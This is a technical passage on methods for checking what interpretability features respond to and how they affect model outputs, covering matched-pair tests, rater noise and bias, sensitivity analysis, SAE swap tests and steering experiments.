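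This problem has affected research on children. *Relationships between magnitude representation, counting and memory in 4- to 7-year-old children* criticises a well-known infant experiment that equalised the total area of the dots. The dots were 1.06 to 2.37 cm across in displays of eight and 0.75 to 1.67 cm in displays of sixteen, so infants could have reacted to dot size rather than number. Similarly, if a formal and an informal sentence have the same number of words and characters, the formal one cannot have longer words on average, though longer words are one of the usual signs of formality.

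In *Modeling the approximate number system*, DeWind, Adams and colleagues (2015) introduced three dimensions that can vary independently within practical limits: number, size and spacing. Size is the total area of the dots times the area of one dot, and spacing is the area of the whole field times the space per dot. If number doubles while size and spacing stay fixed, the total area of the dots rises by 41% and the area of each dot falls by 29%.

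*A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* (Park and Huber, 2022) lists the formulas that connect these dimensions to the familiar ones. We can use the formulas to work out how a feature equal to the base-2 logarithm of each property would change when one dimension doubles.

| Property the feature follows | Number doubles | Size doubles | Spacing doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
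| Total area | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Area of one dot | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total perimeter | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Area of the field | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Three kinds of pair together identify a number feature, although no single pair isolates number. A number feature responds to number and not to size or spacing. A feature that combines total area and dot area could give the same responses only by computing total area divided by dot area, which is the number of dots, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

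### Number sense in neural networks

In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, an early use of these dimensions on deep networks, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) trained 144 small networks without labels to model images of dots. They then trained a linear classifier to tell from a network's activity which of two images had more dots. The images covered every combination of 13 levels each of number, size and spacing, so the three were uncorrelated.

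They estimated how strongly number, size and spacing each affected the classifier's choices and treated the three coefficients as a direction. If only number mattered, this direction would lie along the number axis. After one pass through the training images, its average angle from that axis was 15.6°, and it was closer to total perimeter, at 11.7°. After 200 passes, the angle from number had fallen to 4.5°. The combined effect of size and spacing was then about 8% of the effect of number, down from 28% after one pass. For 40 human volunteers, it was about 19%.

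This shows that a classifier can decode number from the networks, but not that any single feature encodes it, because training rewarded the classifier for combining features in ways that cancelled out size and spacing. When Testolin and colleagues compared activity patterns directly in the best network design, number and total perimeter fitted the fully trained network equally well, each with a rank correlation of 0.33.

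Claims about individual units have been less secure. Nasr and colleagues reported that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in one layer of an image-recognition network were selective for number. They counted a unit as selective if its response varied significantly with number but not with the type of image (in one type, for example, the images had equal total area). *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) repeated the test with more images. The share of selective units fell from 9.6% with 336 images to about 2% with 960 and zero with 3,840. With few images, 12.8% of units appeared selective even in an untrained network.

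Zhang and Wu conclude that the recognition network has no number sense. Their results show that the original evidence was inadequate, but the rule is also flawed because it treats a non-significant response to image type as no response. With enough images, it rejects any unit that size affects even slightly. An equivalence test with a stated margin would be fairer. Still, the rule can be satisfied, since about 60% of units in a network trained to count passed with 4,800 images.

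Park and Huber later showed how a response to number could arise without training. In their model, the total output of a layer of contrast filters followed total area, so it responded equally to number and size. When they divided each filter's output by the activity of its neighbours, the total mostly followed number, with coefficients of 13.7 for number, 1.5 for size and 0.8 for spacing.

In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that process both images and text. In the baseline images, each object had a fixed area, so total area rose with the number of objects. Other images held total area fixed. Accuracy rose from 20% on the baseline images to 32% on these for the three weaker models, and from 78% to 79% for the four stronger ones.

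The improvement is hard to interpret because fixing total area ties object size to number. A single object measured 500 by 500 pixels, compared with 50 by 50 in the baseline, and the objects shrank to the baseline size only when there were 100 of them. The models may have done better because the objects were easier to see, or because object size indicated the number of objects.

Fu and colleagues also trained probes for number on images of coloured dots that kept the baseline positions and areas. Number and total area are perfectly correlated in those images, so no pair of images differs in one and matches in the other. The probes' accuracy therefore cannot show which property they use. Running the trained probes on the images with fixed total area would be a simple way to find out.

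### Noise in the ratings

Overlap doesn't help if the researcher can't measure the property to be matched. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the true property. Suppose the formality rating is

M = A + u,

where the error u is independent of everything else and has a variance of 0.25. The reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which researchers usually consider good.

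With the usual correlation of 0.8, formality at a given length has a variance of 0.36 around its expected value of 0.8B. The ratings at that length have a variance of 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. Only 0.36/0.61, or 59%, of the variation in ratings among sentences of equal length is real. The best estimate of a sentence's true formality is therefore

0.8B + 0.59(M − 0.8B) = 0.59M + 0.33B.

If two sentences have exactly the same formality rating but differ by 1 in length, the longer one is on average 0.33 more formal. That is 41% of the original gap of 0.8, even though the pairs are perfectly matched on the rating. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (Ham and Miratrix, 2022) similarly finds that matching on a noisy measure reduces bias in proportion to the measure's reliability. The rating's overall reliability of 0.8 might suggest that only 20% of the gap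 would remain, but the relevant figure is its reliability among sentences of equal length, which is 59%. At a correlation of 0.95, real formality varies even less among sentences of equal length, and the remaining difference doubles to 0.68.

On 100 control pairs matched exactly on M, f would have an average signed difference of 0.33 with a standard error of 0.09. About 95% of t-tests would indicate a response to length. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show the same problem in regression. In their simulated example, hot weather fully explains why ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths rise together. When they controlled for people's ratings of the heat (reliability 0.4) instead of the temperature, sales and deaths were still significantly related in 92% of simulations of 120 days.

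If the reliability is known and the errors are random, the researcher can correct for the errors, as *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) notes for simple cases. Target pairs one unit apart in rating are only 0.59 apart in true formality, so the signed difference in f is 0.59. Dividing by 0.59 gives a response to formality of 1. The signed difference for control pairs is 0.33, and subtracting the part due to formality, 0.33 × 1, gives a response to length of 0. Without the correction, f would appear to respond to length more than half as strongly as to formality.

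The correlation between two independent groups' ratings of the same sentences estimates the reliability of either group's ratings. In Lahiri's corpus, this correlation was 0.68. Averaging the ratings of two such groups would give a reliability of about 0.81 overall but only 0.52 for news.

A more direct remedy is to match on one set of ratings and check the pairs with a second set. The errors in the second set did not influence which pairs the researcher chose, so they average out. By re-rating a hundred pairs, the researcher could estimate the remaining gap of 0.33 with a standard error of 0.09. If the researcher matches on several rated properties, a different group of people should ideally rate each property, since *Propensity score-based estimators with multiple error-prone covariates* (2017) finds that correlated errors add further bias.

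### Ratings from a model that confuses the properties

Many researchers now ask a language model to do the rating, and its errors may not be random. Suppose it mistakes length for formality to some extent, so that

M = A + kB + u.

The table shows the average difference in true formality between the longer and shorter members of pairs that match exactly on M and differ by 1 in length.

| Rater | One noisy rating | Many ratings averaged |
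|---|---|---|
| Ignores length (k = 0) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Favours long sentences (k = 0.3) | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Penalises long sentences (k = −0.3) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If a rater scores long sentences as more formal than they are, this bias partly cancels the error from noise in the ratings. Averaging more ratings removes the noise but not the bias, so the pairs become less well matched as the ratings get more precise. A feature that encodes only formality would then appear to decrease with length.

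The opposite mistake, accepting an entangled feature as pure, is harder to notice. Suppose a feature equals A + 0.3B + noise, and the averaged ratings also equal A + 0.3B. Sentences with equal ratings would then have equal average activations. The feature would show no response on control pairs and a full response on target pairs, so it would pass as a pure formality feature. The risk is greater when the rater is the model under study or a closely related model, which may mix the two properties in the same way.

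Language models' ratings depend on irrelevant properties. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that prestige cues shifted ratings by 12 to 13 points and that changes in context shifted them by 69 to 85. It warns that such errors can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship. Egami and Shin (2026) note in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that substantial bias can remain even when more than 90% of labels are correct. Using a different model may only change the bias, because models differ in the errors they make (*Benchmark Illusion*, 2026).

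The usual solution is to have people label a random sample and use their labels to correct the result for the whole dataset. For control pairs, people could rate 100 randomly chosen pairs without seeing the model's ratings, and the researcher could adjust for the average gap between the two sets of ratings. The correction loses some precision. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that such methods reduce false positives but don't explicitly limit how many real effects the researcher misses.

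Egami and Shin propose a method that needs no human labels. It combines labels from at least three raters, which may all be language models, and estimates how often each rater is wrong. The raters' errors must be independent given the true label and the recorded features of the text. The researcher can account for a shared bias towards long sentences by including length among those features, but the method fails if the raters share a bias towards something unrecorded. The labels must also be categories, such as formal and informal, rather than values on a continuous scale.

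### Properties nobody measured

The formal and informal members of target pairs may also differ in a property that the researcher never recorded. No test on the pairs can rule this out, but the researcher can calculate how strong such a property would need to be to explain the result.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents a method for this by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. Start from the hypothesis that the feature ignores formality. If nothing else differs systematically within pairs, the formal member has the higher activation in half of the untied pairs. A hidden property could change that probability, p. Rosenbaum's method assumes that the odds are at most Γ to 1 in either direction, which means

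1/(1 + Γ) ≤ p ≤ Γ/(1 + Γ).

At Γ = 1 there is no hidden bias. In the worst case for the sign test, each pair is an independent coin flip with the highest allowed probability. The sparse feature from earlier was higher on the formal member in 70 of 100 untied pairs.

| Γ | Highest allowed probability | Largest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00004 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

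Researchers raise Γ until the worst-case p-value exceeds their threshold (*Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions*, 2020). Here the p-value exceeds 0.05 at a Γ of about 1.6.

We can judge whether 1.6 is large by translating it into a gap between the members of a pair. For the pure length feature, B + noise, target pairs in which the formal member is 0.2 standard deviations longer give a positive difference 61% of the time, which corresponds to a Γ of nearly 1.6. The result with 70 positive pairs is therefore not very robust, despite its tiny p-value, because a hidden property that drove the feature as strongly as length drives this one could explain it with a gap of only about 0.2 standard deviations. The feature f is higher on the formal member in about 92 of 100 target pairs, a result that withstands a Γ of about 6. Such a hidden property would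 need a gap of about 0.76 standard deviations to explain it.

The method can seem too strict because Γ limits the bias in every pair, even the most biased one. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) allows a few pairs to have unlimited bias, and *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) considers the average bias instead. For the sign test in this example, limiting the average bias is enough. If the probability of a positive difference averages 0.6 across pairs, the chance of at least 70 positive pairs is no higher than when the probability is 0.6 in every pair.

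Pairs from a template can have a much more serious bias. If every formal sentence contains "the committee" and every informal one has "they" instead, a feature that detects "committee" will respond more strongly to the formal member of every pair. No finite Γ can account for this bias. The best protection is to build pairs by several methods that are unlikely to share the same flaws, such as human edits, templates and found text, and check that the feature responds similarly in each set.

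Recording more properties leaves fewer hidden ones but also reduces overlap. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, express this trade-off in a bound on the bias from whatever a description of a text leaves out:

bias² ≤ σ²ν²C_Y²C_D².

In a feature test, σ² would be the average squared error in predicting the activation from formality and the recorded properties. The overlap term ν² is larger when the recorded properties predict well which side a text is on. The researcher chooses the two C terms to reflect how much the omitted properties could help predict the activation and the side.

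If each text is equally likely to be formal or informal given its recorded properties, ν² is 4. If those properties make one of the two 95% likely for each text, ν² is 21, and the bound on the bias is 2.3 times as wide for the same σ². A detailed numerical representation of the text may predict the activation very well and still give a wider bound than a short list of properties.

### Pairs unlike anything in ordinary use

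When two properties are almost perfectly correlated, a pair that differs in only one of them must include at least one unusual example. Suppose formality and length correlate at 0.99, and two sentences are equally formal but one standard deviation apart in length. If both are equally atypical, each is about 3.5 standard deviations from the usual formality for its length. Only about one sentence in 4,000 is that far out in a given direction.

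Models can behave differently on such inputs. Zhang and Wu's counting network was 95.6% accurate on images like its training data. When they increased the variation in object size by 50%, accuracy fell to 64.2%, although object size does not affect the correct count. A researcher who tested features only on the altered images might find a response to size that hardly exists in the normal range.

A result that depends entirely on strange inputs is suspect because training did little to shape how the model handles them, so a feature's activation there may be an accident. If someone wants the feature only to flag ordinary formal text, its behaviour on bizarre sentences hardly matters. Fu and colleagues likewise acknowledge that results from their synthetic images may not carry over to real scenes.

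If formality and length always change together in ordinary sentences, those sentences cannot reveal which one the feature follows. The claim that it encodes formality and not length is about what would happen if only one of them changed, so testing it requires unusual pairs. The distinction can also matter in practice, because the mix of texts may change after deployment, or someone may deliberately write unusual text to avoid a detector.

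Lin and colleagues distinguish two effects that correspond to these positions. The natural effect of humour in a film script includes the effect of the optimism that tends to come with it, while the isolated effect is the effect of humour with everything else in the script held fixed. Both are legitimate quantities, but only the isolated effect supports a claim about humour alone. Lin and colleagues also require the researcher to specify which distribution of other properties the isolated effect averages over, such as the distribution in the whole corpus or in the humorous scripts. For formality, averaging over the lengths of real formal sentences would keep at least one member of each pair fairly ordinary.

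A researcher can include pairs that range from mildly to extremely odd, measured for instance by how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, and plot the signed differences against oddness. If the response to length is the same across that range, oddness probably isn't causing it. If the response appears only in the oddest pairs, the claim should be limited to those pairs.

A crossed design also checks whether a feature responds to unusual combinations of the properties. When formality and length are positively correlated, the odd combinations are long informal sentences and short formal ones. Suppose a feature ignores both properties but rises by 0.3 on any odd sentence. Its target difference (formal minus informal) is −0.3 for long sentences and +0.3 for short ones, and its control difference (long minus short) is −0.3 for formal sentences and +0.3 for informal ones. If the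 two combinations are equally odd, both differences average to zero, so oddness alone doesn't make the feature look like a formality or length feature. It instead produces an interaction of −0.6, which a researcher would miss by testing only long sentences or only short ones.

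## From a feature's response to its effect on the model

Even with perfect pairs, establishing the use claim (that the model relies on a feature to produce its output) requires intervening on the feature itself.

### Why response and effect can differ

A feature can pass both pair tests and have no effect on the model's output. Suppose a model stores formality twice, as f = A + noise and as g = A + separate noise of the same size, and its later layers use only g to set the reply's formality, which equals g. On target pairs that differ by one standard deviation in formality, f and the reply's formality both rise by 1 on average. On control pairs, neither changes on average. Across ordinary texts, f and the reply's formality correlate at 0.8. But raising f directly doesn't change the output, because no later layer uses f.

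The output can also change in ways that a feature's activations don't suggest. The SAE's encoder determines when a feature activates, and its decoder determines what the feature adds to the rebuilt activity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs for *SAEBench*, a suite of eight SAE tests, with encoder and decoder weights that matched at the start but could diverge during training. Suppose the encoder of f responds only to formality, while its decoder direction has a component of 0.96 along formality and 0.29 along length. Control pairs would show no response to length, but adding 1 to the activation would move the model's activity by 0.29 along the length direction.

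A feature's effect may also vary between texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed. They compared the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, so reconstruction error could not contribute to the difference. In three SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, few features had the same kind of effect every time.

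Features associated with copying or following a rule in the prompt had especially scattered effects, which makes sense because the word to copy changes with the prompt. A feature could respond to repeated phrases on every matched pair and still make a different word more likely each time.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the researcher copies selected feature values from one input to another and checks what changes in the output. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, created a benchmark of this kind from facts about cities, people and other entities. SAEBench's version works as follows:

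1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a city" and "Paris is in the country of", and encode its activity at the last token of each city's name.
2. Replace the values of selected features for Paris with their values for Tokyo, and keep the rest.
3. Decode the result and put it back into the model in place of its activity at "Paris".
4. Let the model finish the sentence. If the selected features carry the country, the answer should change from France to Japan.
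5. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak the language". The answer should still be French.

If m is a list with a 1 for each selected feature and a 0 for each of the others, the model receives

D(m × z(Tokyo) + (1 − m) × z(Paris)),

where the multiplication is entry by entry. A training procedure finds m from 7,000 examples. Half of them reward changing the intended attribute, and half reward leaving the others alone. Another 3,000 examples then provide the score, which combines two numbers:

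- Cause is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the other entity's value.
- Isolation is the share of swaps that leave a different attribute unchanged.

The final score is (Cause + Isolation)/2. An intervention can score about 0.5 without separating one attribute from the others. If the model knows all the facts, swapping nothing gives a Cause of 0 and an Isolation of 1. Turning Paris completely into Tokyo gives roughly the reverse.

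By this standard, the first SAE results were poor. On Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues' SAE features scored 0.49 on new entities and 0.47 on new prompt wordings. They selected the features with a classifier trained on activations, so the features that best predicted an attribute may not have been the ones that controlled it. Their best method, which learned directions from swaps, scored 0.60 and 0.66 on the same two tests. A similar method scored 0.87 in SAEBench, which uses fewer attributes.

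Recent SAEs do somewhat better. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of 0.54 to 0.60 for one group of SAEs, although their training budgets varied a hundredfold. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual levels of sparsity. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that their method, BeFOND, scored higher on Gemma-2-2B than all the SAEs they compared it with. BeFOND replaces the encoder's single pass with repeated updates, in which overlapping features compete to explain the model's activity.

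Fixing a known fault in the activations doesn't necessarily improve the swap score. The training method in *C²R* (2026) reduced absorption, but its RAVEL score was about the same as an ordinary SAE's.

### What a swap score leaves open

The attributes in RAVEL are not independent. Japan is in Asia, so a model that now places Paris in Japan should, to be consistent, place it in Asia too, but the test counts that as a failure of isolation. Huang and colleagues also found country and language hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried. A low Isolation score could mean that the selected features carry both attributes, or that they carry only the country and later layers infer the language from it.

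The scores count answers, so they miss any side effect too small to change the answer. If a swap lowers the probability of "French" from 90% to 60%, Isolation doesn't change. The average signed change in log-probability would show the drop.

SAEBench also tests a set of features rather than a single one. When Hoang and colleagues used its procedure to find features for a city's country, the procedure selected 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 features in a standard SAE, and 2,828 and 3,654 features in two other kinds of SAE. Most of these would be inactive on any one city, but a high score wouldn't show that a particular feature encodes the country.

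To test one feature, a researcher can swap only that feature's value between the members of a matched pair. For f, this means copying its activation from the formal sentence into the informal one of the same length, then measuring the formality and length of the model's reply. Delisle and Tan ran a similar experiment on subject-verb agreement but copied five features at once. The researcher can apply the same tests and margins to signed differences in the reply's formality and length as to signed differences in activation.

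### Steering grids

A swap gives each feature a value it has on a real input. Steering usually doesn't, because it adds a chosen multiple of the feature's decoder direction at every token, even where the feature is inactive. Researchers often steer a feature at only one strength to confirm a label drawn from its top-activating texts.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that steering a feature at only one strength is not enough to establish its effect on a model. They steered single features, sets of three features, and random directions, each at several positive and negative strengths. The features came from SAEs for three small chat models, and most were more active when a model answered open-ended questions such as "what fascinates you?" than when it wrote recipes or repair instructions.

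The clearest case was a feature in Gemma-2-2B-it whose top-activating texts were mostly disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 97% of the model's answers contained a disclaimer and 6% used a collective "we" voice. Steering at a strength of −200 reduced disclaimers to 61% and raised the "we" voice to 100%. The text was still coherent, with 98% of its usual word variety. The drop in disclaimers fits the feature's label, but one could not have predicted the "we" voice from it.

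The corresponding case in Qwen3-1.7B is weaker. Steering that increased the supposed disclaimer feature by 500 lowered the disclaimer rate from 87.5% to 34.4% and made the answers contemplative in style. But only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering. Standard checks for short or looping text missed this problem, flagging none of the 96 answers.

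Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label based on a feature's top activations may describe only what the feature does at one range of strengths. The Gemma case supports this, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. They screened 50 features in Qwen using a rule fixed in advance and found no further convincing case, partly because the text broke down at the strengths that changed its style. The "we" voice might also be a general effect of perturbing the model. The random-direction control in Gemma measured broken text under positive steering, so it can't rule this out.

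### Matching the size of the push

Comparisons between interventions also need to match the size of the push. Three mutually perpendicular directions of length 1 have a sum of length √3, or about 1.73, so steering all three at strength 10 pushes the model's activity as far as steering one at strength 17.3. If steering all three does more damage than steering one at strength 10, the larger push alone may explain the difference.

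Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also compared interventions of equal size. The table shows their results for negative steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary tasks, such as explaining how an engine works. The three directions in this model overlap slightly, so their sum has a length of 1.79.

| What they steered | Strength | Size of push | Broken answers | Variety of words, relative to normal |
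|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features | −10 | 17.9 | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| One feature | −10 | 10 | 0% | 0.80 |
| One feature | −17.9 | 17.9 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Random directions | −17.9 | 17.9 | 0% | 0.90 |

Three features seem much more damaging than one at equal strength. Most of that difference disappears at equal size, where three features broke five of 24 answers and one feature broke three of 24. Random directions of the same size broke none of 120 answers, so the direction matters as well as the size.

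In Qwen, suppressing three features together sometimes replaced the content of an answer with meaningless codes, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+" in a recipe's ingredient list. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 1 of 90 when a single feature was pushed by about the same amount and 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Five other sets of three features produced no such codes in 360 answers, although they often damaged the text in other ways. The difference from random directions is strong, but the difference from a single feature is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

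The Qwen result also suggests that suppressing a single feature may show no effect if other features can do the same job.

### Visual properties with known effects

Researchers can judge a measure of influence more easily when they know what the model should rely on. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models to label simple pictures "positive" or "negative". They controlled how often properties such as red or square occurred with each label.

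Their method, visual concept ranking, estimates how much a property influences the output without altering the image:

1. Use a separate model, CLIP, to rate how well each image matches a word such as "square".
2. Fit a regression that predicts this rating from the tested model's internal activity. The regression weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v.
3. Calculate how fast the log-probability of "positive" would rise if the activity moved slightly along v, and average this over the images.

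A positive score means a small push along v makes "positive" more likely. This is a calculated intervention, and the score applies only to small pushes.

To check the scores, Janizek and colleagues measured each property's actual effect using 200 images, 50 for each combination of two properties. Across 800 results from models trained with different correlations, the scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.53. The method failed for properties of position, such as left or right.

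They then built a case where correlations should be misleading. In the training images, a reliable property occurred in every positive image and no negative ones, while a spurious property occurred in 10% of positive images and 90% of negative ones. In the images used to study the model, the spurious property occurred in 80% of positive images and 20% of negative ones, which gave the two properties a correlation of 0.6.

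When two properties are correlated, regressing the model's output on only one of them can give the wrong sign for its effect. Suppose the output rises by 1 with the reliable property and falls by 0.3 with the spurious one, and the slope of the reliable property on the spurious one is 0.6. By the omitted-variable formula, the slope of the output on the spurious property alone is −0.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.3.

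Across 60 trained models, visual concept ranking gave the spurious property the expected negative sign 92% of the time. A baseline that correlated CLIP's ratings with each model's output did so only 18% of the time. For the reliable property, both methods gave the expected sign at least 98% of the time.

Janizek and colleagues describe the 92% as the rate of identifying the true effect, but their scoring rule counts agreement with the sign expected from the training data, not with the effect measured in each model. These could differ because the reliable property predicted every training label, so a model could have learned to ignore the spurious one. A negative score would still have counted as correct for that model. The large gap between the methods is good evidence that the baseline follows correlations in the images, but the rate of agreement with measured effects may not be exactly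 92%.

When the researchers applied the method to photographs of skin, it sometimes gave a concept the wrong name even though the concept's influence on the model was real. "Tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) both seemed to pick out the purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. The researchers tested this by adding purple dots to images of plain skin, which creates target pairs for ink. As predicted, the dots made the model more likely to answer "malignant", except on lighter skin when the prompt included worked examples.

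### When pair tests and interventions disagree

Pair tests measure what a feature responds to and interventions measure its effect on the model, so their results can disagree and both be correct. The table gives likely explanations for a supposed formality feature.

| Pair tests | Changing the feature | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to formality only | No change in the reply | The model doesn't use the feature, other features compensate, or the change was too small |
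| Responds to formality only | Reply changes in formality and length | The decoder direction includes length, later layers link the two, or the push was outside the normal range |
| Responds to formality and length | Reply changes in formality only | The encoder mixes the properties, but the decoder direction does not |
| Responds to neither | Reply changes in formality | The direction affects formality, but the feature doesn't detect it in these texts |

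The right test depends on what the researcher wants to do with the feature. A feature used to flag formal text needs to pass the pair tests, whether or not the model uses it. If the goal is to make replies more formal, the intervention needs to work, but the feature can also activate on long informal sentences. Claiming that the model uses its representation of formality when it replies requires both results, preferably on the same pairs and with activations in their normal range.

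A null result from an intervention needs an equivalence test, just as one from control pairs does. Swapping the model's entire activity at the same place is also a useful check. If that leaves the reply unchanged too, the information may already have moved to other tokens, and swapping one feature at that place could not have shown an effect.
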